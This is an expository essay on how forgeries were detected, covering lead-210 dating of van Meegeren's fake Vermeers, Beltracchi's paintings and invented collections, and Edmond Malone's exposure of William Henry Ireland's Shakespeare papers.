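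Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967), a group in Pittsburgh, described a test for telling old white lead from modern white lead. Painters used this pigment, which is made from lead metal, for some two thousand years. The chemist Bernard Keisch extended the work in *Dating works of art through their natural radioactivity* (1968).

The method depends on the small amount of uranium in almost all rock, including lead ore. Uranium decays through a long chain of elements into stable lead. The chain includes radium-226, which has a half-life of about 1,600 years, and, further down, lead-210, a radioactive form of lead with a half-life of about 22 years. In undisturbed ore, the decay of radium supplies lead-210 as fast as the lead-210 itself decays, so the two undergo the same number of disintegrations per minute.

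Smelting upsets this balance because it separates elements by their chemistry. Lead-210 behaves like any other lead and stays with the metal, while most of the radium leaves with the waste slag. Keisch (1970), in *The Mysterious Box*, a booklet for young readers, puts the usual loss of radium at 90 or 95 per cent. Freshly smelted lead and the pigment made from it therefore contain far more lead-210 than their remaining radium can replace. The surplus halves every 22 years until the two rates are equal again.

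Let P₀ be the lead-210 activity when the lead was smelted, P(t) the activity t years later, and R the activity of the radium, all in disintegrations per minute per gram. Then:

P(t) − R = (P₀ − R) × e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.0315 per year

The equation treats R as constant. Over 300 years radium loses only about 12 per cent of its activity, so this makes little difference.

The chemists measured lead-210 indirectly, through polonium-210, a short-lived product that soon reaches the same activity and is easier to count. They needed about 20 milligrams of white lead. They dissolved it, let the polonium collect on a silver disc, and counted the particles it gave off. They then purified the remaining solution and measured the radium.

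The equation gives a painting's age only if P₀ is known. But the 12 ore samples that Keisch and colleagues tested ranged from almost no radioactivity to nearly 200 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead, and the proportion of radium removed in processing also varied enormously. So instead of calculating exact ages, they assumed that a painting was as old as its owner claimed and worked out whether its lead would have had to be impossibly radioactive at the start.

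For the *Emmaus*, the figures that have become a standard textbook example are 8.5 for polonium-210 and 0.8 for radium-226. Suppose the paint was 300 years old. Rearranging the equation gives:

P₀ = R + (P(t) − R) × e^(300λ)

P₀ = 0.8 + (8.5 − 0.8) × 12,734 ≈ 98,050

The factor of 12,734 is so large because 300 years is more than 13 half-lives, and the surplus doubles with each half-life back in time. *Van Meegeren art forgeries*, a set of slides based on M. Braun's differential-equations textbook, gives the same result.

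No known lead has a starting activity close to 98,050. Keisch and colleagues calculated the starting activity of 68 modern and nineteenth-century samples and found that the most common value was about 16 and the highest was between 100 and 200. The textbook example uses a generous ceiling of 30,000, which would require ore with more than 4 per cent uranium. The lead ores richest in uranium contain only a few per cent. Grøn estimates that the lead in the *Emmaus* would have needed ore with about 15 per cent.

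If the lead was only about 30 years old when Keisch tested it, the factor falls from 12,734 to about 2.6, and P₀ is roughly 21, an ordinary value. Keisch reports in his booklet that every suspected van Meegeren he tested had paint no more than 30 or 40 years old.

Two possible problems with the figures are too small to change the conclusion that the painting is modern. Keisch and colleagues counted disintegrations per gram of lead, while the textbook version refers to a gram of white lead. Lead makes up more than three-quarters of the pigment by weight, so the difference is small. Gypsum, a common filler in paint, can interfere with the radium measurement and make an old sample look modern. In their trial it cut the apparent radium to about a quarter of the true amount. If that had happened here, the real radium figure would be 3.2 instead of 0.8, and P₀ would still be above 67,000.

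### The pictures that passed

By contrast, a Dutch still life from 1700 measured 2.34 for polonium and 1.60 for radium, which are equal within the uncertainties. The two were in balance in all ten samples of white lead from the eighteenth century or earlier, but in none of the nineteenth- or twentieth-century samples. The table compares the still life and a modern Dutch pigment with the paintings in the textbook example.

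| Sample | Polonium-210 | Radium-226 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Supper at Emmaus* | 8.5 | 0.8 | Florida State University |
| *The Washing of the Feet* | 12.6 | 0.26 | Florida State University |
| *Woman Reading Music* | 10.3 | 0.3 | Florida State University |
| *Woman Playing Mandolin* | 8.2 | 0.17 | Florida State University |
| *The Lacemaker* | 1.5 | 1.4 | Florida State University |
| *Laughing Girl* | 5.5 (5.2 in Grøn) | 6.0 | Florida State University |
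| Dutch still life, 1700 | 2.34 | 1.60 | Keisch and colleagues |
| White lead made in Holland, 1965 | 16 | 0.11 | Keisch and colleagues |

Grøn is probably mistaken in presenting *The Lacemaker* and the *Laughing Girl* as accepted Vermeers that served as controls. Vermeer did paint a *Lacemaker*, now in the Louvre, but the pictures in the table are almost certainly two others that had once passed as Vermeers, which Keisch's booklet illustrates as *The Lacemaker* and *The Smiling Girl*. Keisch writes that tests had shown them to be fairly old, that some of their materials were not typical of Vermeer, and that scholars now attributed them to a follower.

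Both pictures belong to the National Gallery of Art in Washington, which no longer thinks they are old. The gallery dates *The Smiling Girl* to about 1925 and attributes it to an imitator of Vermeer. The Art Newspaper describes both as crude twentieth-century forgeries. Lopez attributes this *Lacemaker* to van Meegeren himself.

If the gallery is right, two modern forgeries passed the lead test. Their white lead may have been made from an old pipe or roof, which would make it look old because the test measures the time since the lead was smelted. Keisch and colleagues measured a sixteenth-century English pipe and found almost no surplus lead-210. They also warned that natural mineral pigments can contain enough radium to hide the imbalance in a modern white lead. A sample might also include paint from an older picture underneath. It is not clear which of these explanations, if any, applies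 to the Washington pictures.

The 1967 paper also contains a worked example, "hypothetical painting B", with the same figures as *The Lacemaker*, 1.5 and 1.4. A statistical test put the odds against it having been painted after 1900 at more than 100 to 1. Those odds assume that a forger would have used ordinary white lead and that the sample contained nothing else. But a forger might use a different white lead, and a badly chosen sample might include other material.

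The lead test is therefore much better at exposing modern paint than at proving paint is old. The only good innocent explanation for a large surplus of lead-210, as in the *Emmaus*, is later repainting. One would expect lead-210 and radium to be in balance in a real Vermeer, but also in a careful forgery or an imitation painted in Vermeer's lifetime.

The test also becomes less useful as a forgery ages. The surplus in the *Emmaus* was 7.7 when Keisch tested it in the late 1960s, and it should have fallen to about 1.2 by 2026, with polonium at roughly 2.0 and radium at 0.8. Measurement errors as large as those of the 1960s could nearly hide that gap.

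### Later pigment analysis and dating

In 2011, Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen published the analysis that found nineteenth-century pigments in the *Emmaus*. CODART credits the study to two art historians, a conservator and a scientist.

The *Emmaus* was already known to be modern, but the late pigments suggest that the forgery was easier to detect than people had thought. Detection had seemed to require a test for a resin that nobody expected, or a radioactive method not yet developed. Pigment analysis, however, was already established in the 1930s, and laboratory evidence had counted against Wacker in 1932. Whether a chemist in 1937 would have found the late pigments depends on which they were and where the sample came from, but the buyers would have had a reasonable chance of catching the fake if they had asked for a thorough analysis.

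Since Keisch's work, scientists have developed other ways to study white lead, including radiocarbon dating. In the traditional process, manufacturers exposed lead to vinegar fumes and to carbon dioxide from fermenting dung or bark, so the pigment took in carbon from recently living things. Hendriks, Kradolfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dual isotope system analysis of lead white in artworks*, dated this carbon in British and Swiss paintings of known age. Some later factories used carbon dioxide from coal or other fossil sources, which contains no radiocarbon and makes the pigment appear thousands of years old. In a supposed Vermeer, that result would be a clear sign that the pigment was modern.

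But many manufacturers kept using the traditional process into the twentieth century, and radiocarbon dating is imprecise for the period from about 1700 to 1950. For one portrait signed in 1813, Hendriks and colleagues got possible dates from the sixteenth century to the middle of the twentieth. A white lead from the 1930s might therefore be indistinguishable from one that Vermeer could have bought.

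Radiocarbon dating is often more useful on the oil in the paint than on the pigment or the canvas, because a forger needs fresh oil but can reuse old cloth. Lab Manager's *Exposing Modern Forgers* describes a painting whose canvas fitted its supposed nineteenth-century date but whose oil showed that it was a fake. Forgeries made after the mid-1950s are the easiest to detect, because nuclear tests sharply raised the level of radiocarbon in the air and in the plants that supply the oil. Van Meegeren worked too early for this rise to expose his forgeries.

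The other method measures the proportions of lead's stable isotopes, which differ between ores of different ages and origins and don't change during smelting. In *Time-dependent variation of lead isotopes of lead white*, D'Imporzano, Keune and colleagues (2021) measured these proportions in 77 well-dated paintings by 27 artists. They found a clear shift between 1642 and 1647, around the time of the English Civil War, when the supply of English lead to Dutch pigment makers changed. The proportions can therefore help to place a seventeenth-century painting before or after the 1640s, which Keisch's method could not do.

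All of Vermeer's known work comes after the shift. VU Amsterdam's *Vermeer in the lab* (2025) reports that white lead from eight undisputed Vermeers matches what Dutch makers produced between 1650 and 1675, with lead that probably came from Derbyshire. White lead from a newly proposed Vermeer can be compared with these results, and modern lead from Australia, for example, would not match. The scientists also tested the paint covering a Cupid in Vermeer's *Girl Reading a Letter*. It differed slightly from the original paint but fell within the range for the seventeenth-century Netherlands, and they could not date it precisely.

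Lead can occasionally help link a picture to a particular studio. Hendriks and colleagues cite work suggesting that the white lead in *Saint Praxedis*, a disputed early Vermeer, came from the same batch as the white lead in another of his paintings. Matching isotopes are stronger evidence than a matching style, because they are invisible and a seventeenth-century copyist could not have imitated them. But another painter in Delft could have bought pigment from the same batch.

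## Wolfgang Beltracchi's paintings and their invented collection

The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi (born 1951) sold new paintings as the work of early twentieth-century artists such as Max Ernst, Heinrich Campendonk and André Derain. He had tried Old Masters in his youth but found them too much work, since the glazes took weeks and a wooden panel could warp while the paint dried. Modern pictures were quicker to make, but buyers expected more paperwork. A supposed Vermeer could turn up in a linen cupboard after 260 years, but a painting from 1914 had probably passed through galleries that printed catalogues and labelled their stock. Beltracchi and his wife Helene therefore also forged the paintings' provenance.

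### Titles without pictures

KimStim's *Beltracchi* (2019), the press kit for a documentary about him, reprints a 2012 *Der Spiegel* interview that explains how he chose his subjects. He invented some to suit a particular phase of an artist's career. For others, he took a title from a list of the artist's works, choosing a painting that scholars thought was lost and that nobody had a picture of.

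Van Meegeren had also painted to fill a gap in the record, but historians only suspected that Vermeer had made more religious pictures. A catalogue entry showed that the lost painting had existed, and gave Beltracchi a title and date to work with. Since nobody knew what the painting looked like, nobody could say that his version looked wrong. But the entry wasn't evidence that his canvas was the lost one, because anyone could read it in a library and paint a picture to fit.

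Before forging Derain, Beltracchi read the literature, studied original paintings because printed colours are often wrong, and visited Collioure, the fishing port where Derain spent the summer of 1905 with Matisse. He said he wanted to find a painter's "creative center" and see the new picture through that painter's eyes. He also thought that speed was part of style, and that a forger would get something wrong by spending one hour or four on a small canvas if the artist needed two or three.

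He doesn't seem to have managed this with Campendonk, although the result was convincing. Blumenroth, Nieberle and Heydenreich (2014), in *Möglichkeiten und Grenzen kunsttechnologischer Untersuchungen*, draw on an examination of 18 Campendonk paintings and on tests of eight Beltracchi forgeries. Campendonk often built up colour in thin layers and let each dry at least partly before adding the next. Beltracchi apparently worked much faster and added new paint while the paint beneath was still wet, so the colours mixed in a way the researchers had not seen in Campendonk's work.

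### The Knops and Jägers collections

In the 1980s Beltracchi's partner Otto Schulte-Kellinghaus claimed that his grandfather, a master tailor called Knops, had left him an art collection. In the 1990s the Beltracchis added a second collection, which they said had belonged to Helene's grandfather, the Cologne businessman Werner Jägers. Both men had supposedly bought from Alfred Flechtheim, a well-known Jewish dealer who had to leave Germany in the 1930s. Knops had supposedly hidden his pictures from the Nazis, which would explain why nobody had seen them.

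Jägers was a real person, but he was born in 1912, so he would have been a child or teenager when he supposedly bought modern art in the 1920s.

Beltracchi stuck labels on the backs of the paintings. The labels had the words "Sammlung Flechtheim" (Flechtheim Collection) and a woodcut portrait of a man. *True scale of alleged Beltracchi forgeries revealed* (Michalska, Burns and Rivetti, 2011) reports that Flechtheim never produced these labels or any others, and that this discovery first alerted investigators. Beltracchi later called the labels idiotic and said they had been a joke that he had expected to work once or twice.

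The labels worked for years, partly because each sale made the next label look more familiar. When the Cologne auction house Lempertz defended its sale of a forged Campendonk in court, it said it already knew the label from a 1995 Christie's catalogue and later catalogues. The judges answered that the earlier appearances showed only that nobody had settled whether the label was genuine. Buyers of the later false Vermeers had made a similar mistake when they compared each new picture with the *Emmaus*.

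From about 2003, buyers wanted more documents, and some asked whether any family photographs showed the paintings. Beltracchi bought a 1920s camera, old film and darkroom equipment at flea markets. Helene put on an old-fashioned blouse and posed as her own grandmother in front of photocopies of the pictures, because the couple had already sold the forgeries. The Conversation's *The secret to all great art forgeries* calls an archival photograph the "Holy Grail" of provenance. Beltracchi also faked a photograph of a 1928 exhibition at Flechtheim's gallery, with his forged Léger among the pictures on the wall. He reconstructed the gallery's skirting board for it, though the final photograph didn't show it.

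Documents are an independent check only if the forger could not have supplied them. The labels and photographs all came from the people selling the pictures, so their agreement proved nothing. The Beltracchis had much less control over what other members of the Jägers family remembered. On 9 August 2010 a gallery hired a private investigator, who questioned Jägers's relatives and reported two days later that he had not been a collector. Anyone who had bought or sold a "Jägers" picture in the previous fifteen years could have tried the same thing.

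### The sale of *Red Picture with Horses*

Helene's sister brought *Red Picture with Horses* to Lempertz in September 2006. The standard catalogue of Campendonk's work listed a 1914 oil painting of that title and gave its size and whereabouts as unknown. The 1914 painting had hung as number 11 in a 1920 exhibition at Flechtheim's gallery in Düsseldorf. The label on the back of the picture brought to Lempertz also read "Nr. 11". Beltracchi only had to copy the number to make a trusting reader think the label and the catalogue confirmed each other.

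Lempertz had some reason for caution, because in 1995 it had returned another "Jägers" picture with a Flechtheim label, supposedly by Hans Purrmann, which it suspected was a forgery. It had since sold six works from the same source without trouble. Its staff judged the new picture by eye, and the firm wrote to the Campendonk catalogue's author, who didn't reply. It did not investigate the provenance or commission scientific tests.

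The auction catalogue nevertheless presented the attribution as certain. It wrongly stated that the 1920 exhibition catalogue had illustrated the painting. It also noted that one motif repeated a Campendonk watercolour that scholars had often published, and treated this as a sign that Campendonk had painted the work. But a forger would naturally borrow from a well-known work, so the repetition was weak evidence.

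On 29 November 2006 the Maltese company Trasteco bought the picture for a hammer price of €2.4 million, or €2.88 million with fees. Lempertz had estimated €800,000 to €1.2 million. It was the highest price for a picture at a German auction that year.

Within days, the gallery handling the purchase said it wanted an opinion from the art historian who wrote the Campendonk catalogue. She insisted that the Doerner Institute in Munich first examine the painting scientifically. This delayed her opinion by more than a year and led to the forgery's exposure.

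### Titanium white

The Doerner Institute reported in March 2008 that two layers on the front of the painting contained titanium white in the crystal form called rutile. Industrial production of this form began in 1937 or 1938. The British scientist Nicholas Eastaugh also found rutile in a second examination that year.

The crystal form mattered because a few artists in touch with researchers had experimented with titanium pigments before 1916. X-ray fluorescence, which identifies chemical elements without taking a sample, can detect titanium but not its crystal form. To identify the form, scientists had to take samples and study them by X-ray diffraction. Blumenroth and colleagues map 50 fluorescence measurements across the picture, and many of them detected titanium. Using microscopy and ultraviolet light, the scientists could also rule out the possibility that the titanium was only in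 later retouching.

The rutile was stronger evidence against the painting's date than against Campendonk's authorship, because he lived until 1957 and could have used it late in life. But a picture he painted then could not have hung in Flechtheim's gallery in 1920, so the sellers' story was false either way.

Beltracchi blamed a tube of Dutch zinc white whose label did not mention that it contained a little titanium white. He said he usually mixed his own colours but had run out of some pigments. Michalska (2012), in *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi*, reports a lecture in which Eastaugh agreed that the titanium white got in by accident, and said that Beltracchi had checked his paints for it but failed to detect it. Michalska places the pigment in a painted sketch on the back of the work. If it had been only there, the sketch could have been added later, but the Doerner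 Institute also found titanium white on the front, which a later sketch cannot explain.

Beltracchi had planned for other tests. He couldn't remove all of the old painting from the canvas, so he worked its rising diagonal into his own composition to keep it from standing out in an X-ray. He also added false dirt and varnish, and on some pictures he left a clean strip at the edge, as if a frame had protected it.

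Other physical details were wrong. After 1913 Campendonk preferred to stretch canvas that was already primed white, but Beltracchi primed this one after stretching it. The "wormholes" in the frame were drilled straight enough to see through, whereas real woodworm leave winding tunnels. Blumenroth and colleagues treat such clues cautiously, since someone else might have changed a stretcher or added the strips of wood later. They also published their comparison after Beltracchi had confessed, when it was much easier to know what differences to look for.

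Beltracchi might have been caught even if he had avoided titanium. X-ray fluorescence alone would not have exposed two of his other fakes, a "Heinrich Nauen" and a "Pechstein", because it showed no suspicious pigment in them. Microscopy then revealed artificial dirt, and Raman spectroscopy, which identifies substances by how they scatter laser light, revealed phthalocyanine blue, a synthetic pigment from the 1930s.

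In September 2012 the Cologne Regional Court ordered Lempertz to pay Trasteco a further €2.09 million. The judges thought that a firm could not present a long-lost picture at this price as certainly genuine without a laboratory test, though they did not require tests for every auction. A test would have cost less than €10,000, while the commission would have been at least €256,000 at the low estimate. They also observed that an assessment by eye is less likely to catch a more gifted forger. The two sides later settled out of court.

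### Werner Spies and the "Max Ernsts"

Werner Spies, a former director of the museum at the Centre Pompidou in Paris and a leading authority on Max Ernst, declared seven of Beltracchi's fakes genuine. One of them, *Tremblement de terre*, sold for $1.1 million at Sotheby's in 2009. The publisher Daniel Filipacchi, a major collector of Surrealist art, bought another, *La Forêt (2)*, for about $7 million, according to DW.

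Der Spiegel asked Beltracchi whether he had paid Spies a total of €400,000 for the seven appraisals. He replied that it was "quite possible" and agreed that this was 8 or 9 per cent of the selling price. Beltracchi is a convicted fraudster, and his answer only partly confirms the payment. If it is true, Spies's opinion was not independent of the sale, though he could still have given it honestly.

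An endorsement like his could also help a forgery get into a museum exhibition and a famous collection, which added genuine records to its false provenance. A later buyer could check several owners and find that every one was real except the first.

In 2013, a French court ordered Spies to reimburse a collector who had bought one of the fakes. The Versailles appeal court reversed the ruling in December 2015, as The Art Newspaper reports in *Judgment against Max Ernst expert Werner Spies overturned in appeal*. The judges held that a scholar who gives an opinion for a catalogue of an artist's work, outside any particular sale, is less responsible than an expert consulted about a sale, and need not have every work tested scientifically. This is reasonable, since tests cost money and require samples, but it means buyers can't assume that anyone has tested the paint of a work in the catalogue.

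### The verdict and the remaining fakes

Police arrested the Beltracchis in August 2010. In October 2011 a Cologne court sentenced Wolfgang to six years in prison, Schulte-Kellinghaus to five and Helene to four, and gave her sister a suspended sentence. The case covered 14 paintings, which had allegedly earned the couple about €16 million. Including later resales, losses totaled €34 million.

The defendants were sentenced after confessing as part of a deal. Without the deal, the court would have had to establish whether Beltracchi had painted each picture, which would have been difficult because there was little direct evidence.

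After the trial, police published a list of 53 suspected forgeries, including the 14 covered by the trial. Michalska and colleagues name several that Christie's and Sotheby's had sold, such as a "Campendonk" *Girl with Swan* that fetched £67,500 at Christie's in 1995. Most of the sales beyond those 14 were too old to prosecute. Beltracchi says he forged works by about 50 artists, and he has refused to say how many pictures he painted or where they hang. In 2024–25, museums in Japan identified Beltracchi fakes in their collections.

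### Provenance papers written by AI

Beltracchi had to find old photographic paper and rebuild part of a gallery, but many modern provenance documents are only text. Wilkins's *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art* summarises a Financial Times report from December 2025 on people using AI chatbots to write false invoices, valuations and certificates of authenticity. ArtDependence's *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* quotes Harry Smith of the valuation firm Gurr Johns, who said a fraudster no longer has to invent a "professorial expert" because AI can do it.

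The most detailed example is an insurance claim for a large collection of paintings. The claimant sent an adjuster dozens of certificates that looked convincing at first. ForkLog reports that the description field was identical for every painting, and Wilkins mentions clues in the files' metadata. The adjuster concluded that the whole collection was fake. Certificates like these are a good reason to refuse a claim, although they don't settle who painted the pictures. The evidence that such fraud is spreading comes mostly from insurers and brokers talking to reporters, so it gives little idea of how common the fraud is.

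Some owners honestly believed the false histories of their paintings, because they had asked a chatbot to find records and it had invented references. An owner's evident sincerity is therefore a weaker reason to trust a painting's papers than it used to be.

Grace Best-Devereux, a claims adjuster at Sedgwick, worries that she may soon be unable to tell from a document's wording that it needs investigating. Judging a certificate by its wording has the same weakness as judging a painting by its style. It is safer to contact the gallery or archive named on the document, using details that the seller did not provide, and ask whether its files contain a copy. Checks on paperwork can still stop a sale. In *Man jailed as Sotheby’s due diligence foils antiquities fraud*, Pryor (2026) reports the sentencing of Andrew Crowley, who had tried to sell statues through Sotheby’s with forged provenance documents.

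## William Henry Ireland's Shakespeare papers

William Henry Ireland (1775–1835), a clerk in a London law office, forged documents that people wanted for their own sake, whereas Beltracchi forged them to help sell his pictures. Between 1794 and 1796 he produced letters, contracts and receipts in Shakespeare's name, a statement of Shakespeare's religious beliefs, a manuscript of *King Lear* and an unknown play, *Vortigern*. The only known examples of Shakespeare's handwriting were a few signatures on his will and on property deeds, so there was very little to compare the papers with.

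William Henry Ireland was a clerk. His father, Samuel, was an engraver who collected old books and relics. In *An Authentic Account of the Shaksperian Manuscripts, &c* (1796), William Henry recalls his father saying that he would give all his curious books for a single line in Shakespeare's hand.

### Old paper and a bookbinder's ink

Ireland's first experiment was a letter from an Elizabethan author to the queen, written in ordinary ink weakened with water, but it looked too modern. A bookbinder's workman then mixed a few drops of acid with a liquid used for marbling book covers, and writing in this mixture turned brown when Ireland held the paper to the fire. Princeton University's *Confessions of a Shakespeare Forger* (2016) compares the colour to that of ancient iron-gall ink.

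Ireland bought most of his old paper from a bookseller in St Martin's Lane. At first he chose leaves without a watermark, because he didn't know which marks belonged to the period. Then he heard admiring visitors say that the right watermarks would be strong evidence that the papers were genuine, so he found out that a jug had been the most common mark and used as much jug-marked paper as he could get.

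In December 1794 William Henry Ireland gave his father a forged lease between Shakespeare, the actor John Heminges and a couple named Fraser. He had copied the signature from a printed facsimile and much of the wording from a printed copy of a real deed, and had torn the seal off an old deed. The Heralds' Office accepted the lease as genuine. A visitor decided that the figure on the seal was a quintain, a target for lance practice, and people took it for Shakespeare's pun on his own name.

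Ireland said the papers came from a rich gentleman who wanted to stay anonymous. When people wondered why anyone would part with such a treasure, he added that the gentleman had given him everything of Shakespeare's as a reward for finding a deed among the gentleman's papers that settled a property dispute. When they worried that a descendant of Shakespeare might claim the papers, he forged a deed of gift to an earlier William Henry Ireland, who had supposedly saved the poet from drowning.

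### What the admirers praised

From February 1795, Samuel Ireland invited literary men to his house to see the papers. James Boswell, Samuel Johnson's biographer, knelt to kiss them and said he could now die contented. Visitors could sign a certificate stating that they believed the papers were genuine, and Boswell and the poet laureate, Henry James Pye, both signed it.

The profession of faith won particular praise for its language. People had criticised a Catholic profession supposedly by Shakespeare's father as superstitious, so William Henry Ireland wrote a simple one to show that the son was a Protestant. He wrote it directly on the old paper, without a draft. The classical scholar Samuel Parr and the critic Joseph Warton heard Samuel Ireland read it aloud. According to William Henry, one of them said that the church service contained very fine things, "but here is a man has distanced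 us all". The exact words come only from the forger, who was proud of them, but both men did admire the profession.

Ireland also rewrote *King Lear* to suit the many readers who wanted to believe that actors and printers had added the coarse passages in Shakespeare's plays. He left out or altered lines that he thought beneath the poet. Near the end, he replaced a couplet by the loyal Kent that critics had ridiculed with seven lines about death as an unknown land. Readers concluded that Shakespeare had been a purer and more even writer than they had thought. Van Meegeren later did something similar when he painted the religious Vermeer that historians were expecting.

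*Vortigern* was harder to praise, but people didn't treat its faults as evidence of forgery. Ireland took the story of the British king and his Saxon bride from Holinshed's *Chronicles*, a source Shakespeare had used, and wrote more than two thousand lines. People called the play uneven but said that Shakespeare's plays usually had the same errors. They ranked it above his worst plays and well below his best. A reader who reasons this way can accept almost any play as Shakespeare's, because both good and bad lines seem consistent with his authorship.

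Some believers had arguments that did not depend on taste. Colonel Francis Webb pointed out that the paper was old, and others thought there were too many documents for anyone to have forged them all. But a forger could write on blank leaves that were two hundred years old, and an industrious one could produce that many documents. Ireland admits that he kept adding papers partly because he thought a larger collection would be more convincing.

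### Malone's *Inquiry*

Samuel Ireland published a volume of the papers on 24 December 1795. In the preface he refused to name their owner, and argued that a critic who needed the name was admitting that his own skill was worthless. Edmond Malone (1741–1812), an Irish barrister and the leading Shakespeare scholar of the time, replied on 31 March 1796 with a book of more than four hundred pages.

In *An Inquiry into the Authenticity of Certain Miscellaneous Papers and Legal Instruments*, Malone wanted the owner's name because every detail of a provenance gives other people something to check, though he agreed that the name would not authenticate a single paper. A claim that the owner lived in Derbyshire, or that his great-grandfather had got the papers from Shakespeare's attorney, might turn out to be false. A person who brought a will to court and refused to say where he had found it would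 not get a hearing.

Malone then set provenance aside and tried to prove that the papers were forged by examining their spelling, wording, dates and handwriting. He worked from the printed text and facsimiles because he chose not to inspect the originals at the Irelands' house, in case his visit lent the papers credibility. His case therefore did not rely on the ink or paper. He complained that the volume did not cover watermarks, but the jug watermarks on Ireland's paper would probably have reassured anyone who checked.

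### The letter from Queen Elizabeth

Malone applied all four tests to the first item in the volume, an undated letter from Elizabeth I. In it she thanks "goode Masterre William" for his pretty verses and says she is leaving London for Hampton for the holidays. She tells him to bring his best actors to amuse her there, and not to be slow but to "comme toe usse bye Tuesdaye nexte asse the lord Leycesterre wille bee withe usse". The letter is addressed to the Globe by Thames. A note in "Shakespeare's" hand says that the letter should be kept with all possible care.

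Elizabethans did not spell consistently, so one odd form would prove little. Malone objected to the spelling as a whole, because nearly every word has extra letters. He had read thousands of old documents from the time of Henry IV onwards and had never seen *and* with a final *e*. He also compared the forged letter with the Queen's own writing. In a statement of 1549 and a letter from the 1560s, she wrote *and* fourteen times, *to* sixteen times and *be* seventeen times, and never spelled them *ande*, *toe* or *bee*. The forged letter also misspells the name of the Earl of Leicester, her favourite for some thirty years, which she would have seen constantly in the records of her Privy Council.

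In the forged letter, the Queen "complements" Shakespeare on his verses. Malone found no such verb in any writer of her reign, and when it appeared decades later, people complemented *with* someone. She also wants the actors to amuse her, but a dictionary of 1611 explains the French source of *amuse* as making someone muse or wonder, or delaying them with talk. This evidence is less secure than the spelling, because a word can be in use for years before a dictionary includes it. Malone knew that his objections varied in strength. For example, he doubted that anyone then called written verses "pretty", but said he would not rely on it. He also pointed out that one certain anachronism would be enough to prove the forgery.

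The Queen would have had to write the letter before Leicester died in September 1588. Shakespeare was only 24 in 1588, and Malone thought he had not reached London before 1586 or 1587, so a letter addressing him as the head of a company had to come from the last years of Leicester's life. Leicester spent much of that time in the Netherlands, but he was in England from late November 1586 to June 1587, and again from about December 1587 until his death. The Privy Council's registers show that the Queen spent the holidays at Greenwich in both winters. One defender of the papers suggested that Shakespeare might have performed for her after she visited the army at Tilbury in August 1588, but Malone objected that this would put Christmas in August.

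The address is even harder to explain, because the Globe was not built until after Leicester's death. Maps of London from the 1560s and 1570s show no theatre in Southwark, the district south of the Thames where the Globe later stood. A map of 1593 shows one playhouse there, which Malone identified as the Rose. Malone guessed from a bond between the actor Richard Burbage and a carpenter that the Globe was built in 1594. It was actually built in 1599, but this mistake does not weaken his argument, since Leicester was dead by either date. There is no evidence of an earlier building called the Globe.

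**Handwriting.** Malone found six errors in the Queen's signature alone. Two were that it sloped, whereas her real signature was upright, and that it was too small for the late 1580s, when she was signing her name larger than she had when younger. The rest of the letter looked nothing like her writing. He concluded that the forger had seen her signature but never her ordinary handwriting. Ireland later confirmed that he had worked from a signature in his father's collection.

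Malone was nearly as successful with a letter supposedly from the Earl of Southampton, Shakespeare's patron. The handwriting was so irregular that he inferred the forger had no model. Ireland could not find a signature of Southampton's, so he had invented the handwriting, using his left hand to make it look different from Shakespeare's. Genuine letters by Southampton did survive, and Malone printed parts of two of them.

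### Malone's weaker arguments

Malone also noticed that the forger had copied from Malone's own edition of Shakespeare, including its mistakes. When Malone prepared a specimen of the poet's full name for the engraver, he needed a model for one *r* and took a German form from an unrelated manuscript. No known signature of Shakespeare's contained that form, but it appeared in the "Shakespeare" letter to Southampton. This is a good clue because it shows that something is wrong and also suggests where the forger got his information.

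His argument about the spelling of Shakespeare's name was weaker. He had once read the last signature on the will as "Shakspeare", but had since decided that the poet always wrote "Shakspere" and that any paper with the other spelling must be a forgery. Later scholars have generally returned to his first reading. A handful of signatures could also hardly show how a man spelled his name all his life.

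Some of Malone's other arguments were about taste or politics. In a love letter to "Anna Hatherrewaye", the young Shakespeare says that the "gyldedde bawble" on a king's head would not give him half the joy of braiding a lock of hair for her. Malone spends several pages on this, detects the sentiments of a modern republican, and quotes loyal speeches from the plays to show that Shakespeare revered kings. But characters in a play need not share their author's opinions, and a lover may well say that he doesn't care about a crown. The Stratford parish records were better evidence, since they gave the family's name as Hathaway.

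The accounts contained plainer mistakes. One records extra pay for the actor John Lowin after a performance for Leicester, when Lowin was at most twelve. Another paper on Leicester was originally dated 1590. A visitor remarked that the earl had died two years earlier, and the Irelands tore the date off. Malone noticed that a receipt in the printed volume was missing its date, but it still named Leicester and so had to come from before his death in September 1588.

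### The performance and the confession

*Vortigern* opened at Drury Lane on 2 April 1796, two days after Malone's book appeared. Richard Brinsley Sheridan, the theatre's manager, had bought the play, and John Philip Kemble took the leading role. The audience listened fairly well at first, then began to laugh, and at one point the noise stopped the performance. When an actor announced a repeat performance, the audience was in uproar until the management promised something else, and the production closed after one night.

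One defender of the papers had looked to this audience to vindicate the play. But the audience's reaction, good or bad, was poor evidence of authorship. Many spectators must have known about Malone's book. Ireland also blamed hostile actors, Kemble above all, and a bad enough performance can make an audience laugh at a genuine play.

Ireland published his confession late in 1796, mainly to clear his father, Samuel, whom the public suspected of helping him. Samuel didn't believe the confession. He still thought that Shakespeare had written the papers and that his son lacked the ability to forge them. Van Meegeren met much the same objection when people said a third-rate painter could not have made the *Emmaus*, and Ireland had already answered it much as van Meegeren later did. He had written part of an account of the affair in the forged hand while the lawyer Albany Wallis watched. He also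 left Wallis the remaining ink, a piece of the tapestry that had supplied string for the bundles, and plans for further plays.

### An impression and a fact about usage

Many people had rejected the papers without Malone's research. The classicist Richard Porson and the antiquary Joseph Ritson recognised them as forgeries, and a newspaper editor was mocking the papers by February 1795. Malone says he needed only one reading to reject them. In his confession, Ireland asked why Malone had needed over four hundred pages to expose the fraud if it was so obvious.

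Parr and Warton were learned too, but they thought the prose was sublime, while Porson thought it was bad. Neither side could point to a fact that settled the matter. An impression of greatness is also weak evidence of who wrote something. Even if the profession of faith had been finer than the English liturgy, a gifted clerk might still have written it.

Anyone could try to refute Malone's claim about *and* by looking for *ande* in an Elizabethan manuscript, whatever they thought of the prose. A reader moved by the profession of faith had no comparable way to discover that he was wrong. Malone even reported a counterexample to one of his own claims. He had said that the "town" in *Hamptowne* was foreign to the period, then found that a clerk had written "Hamptown-Court" in 1562. This weakened that objection but did not affect the others.

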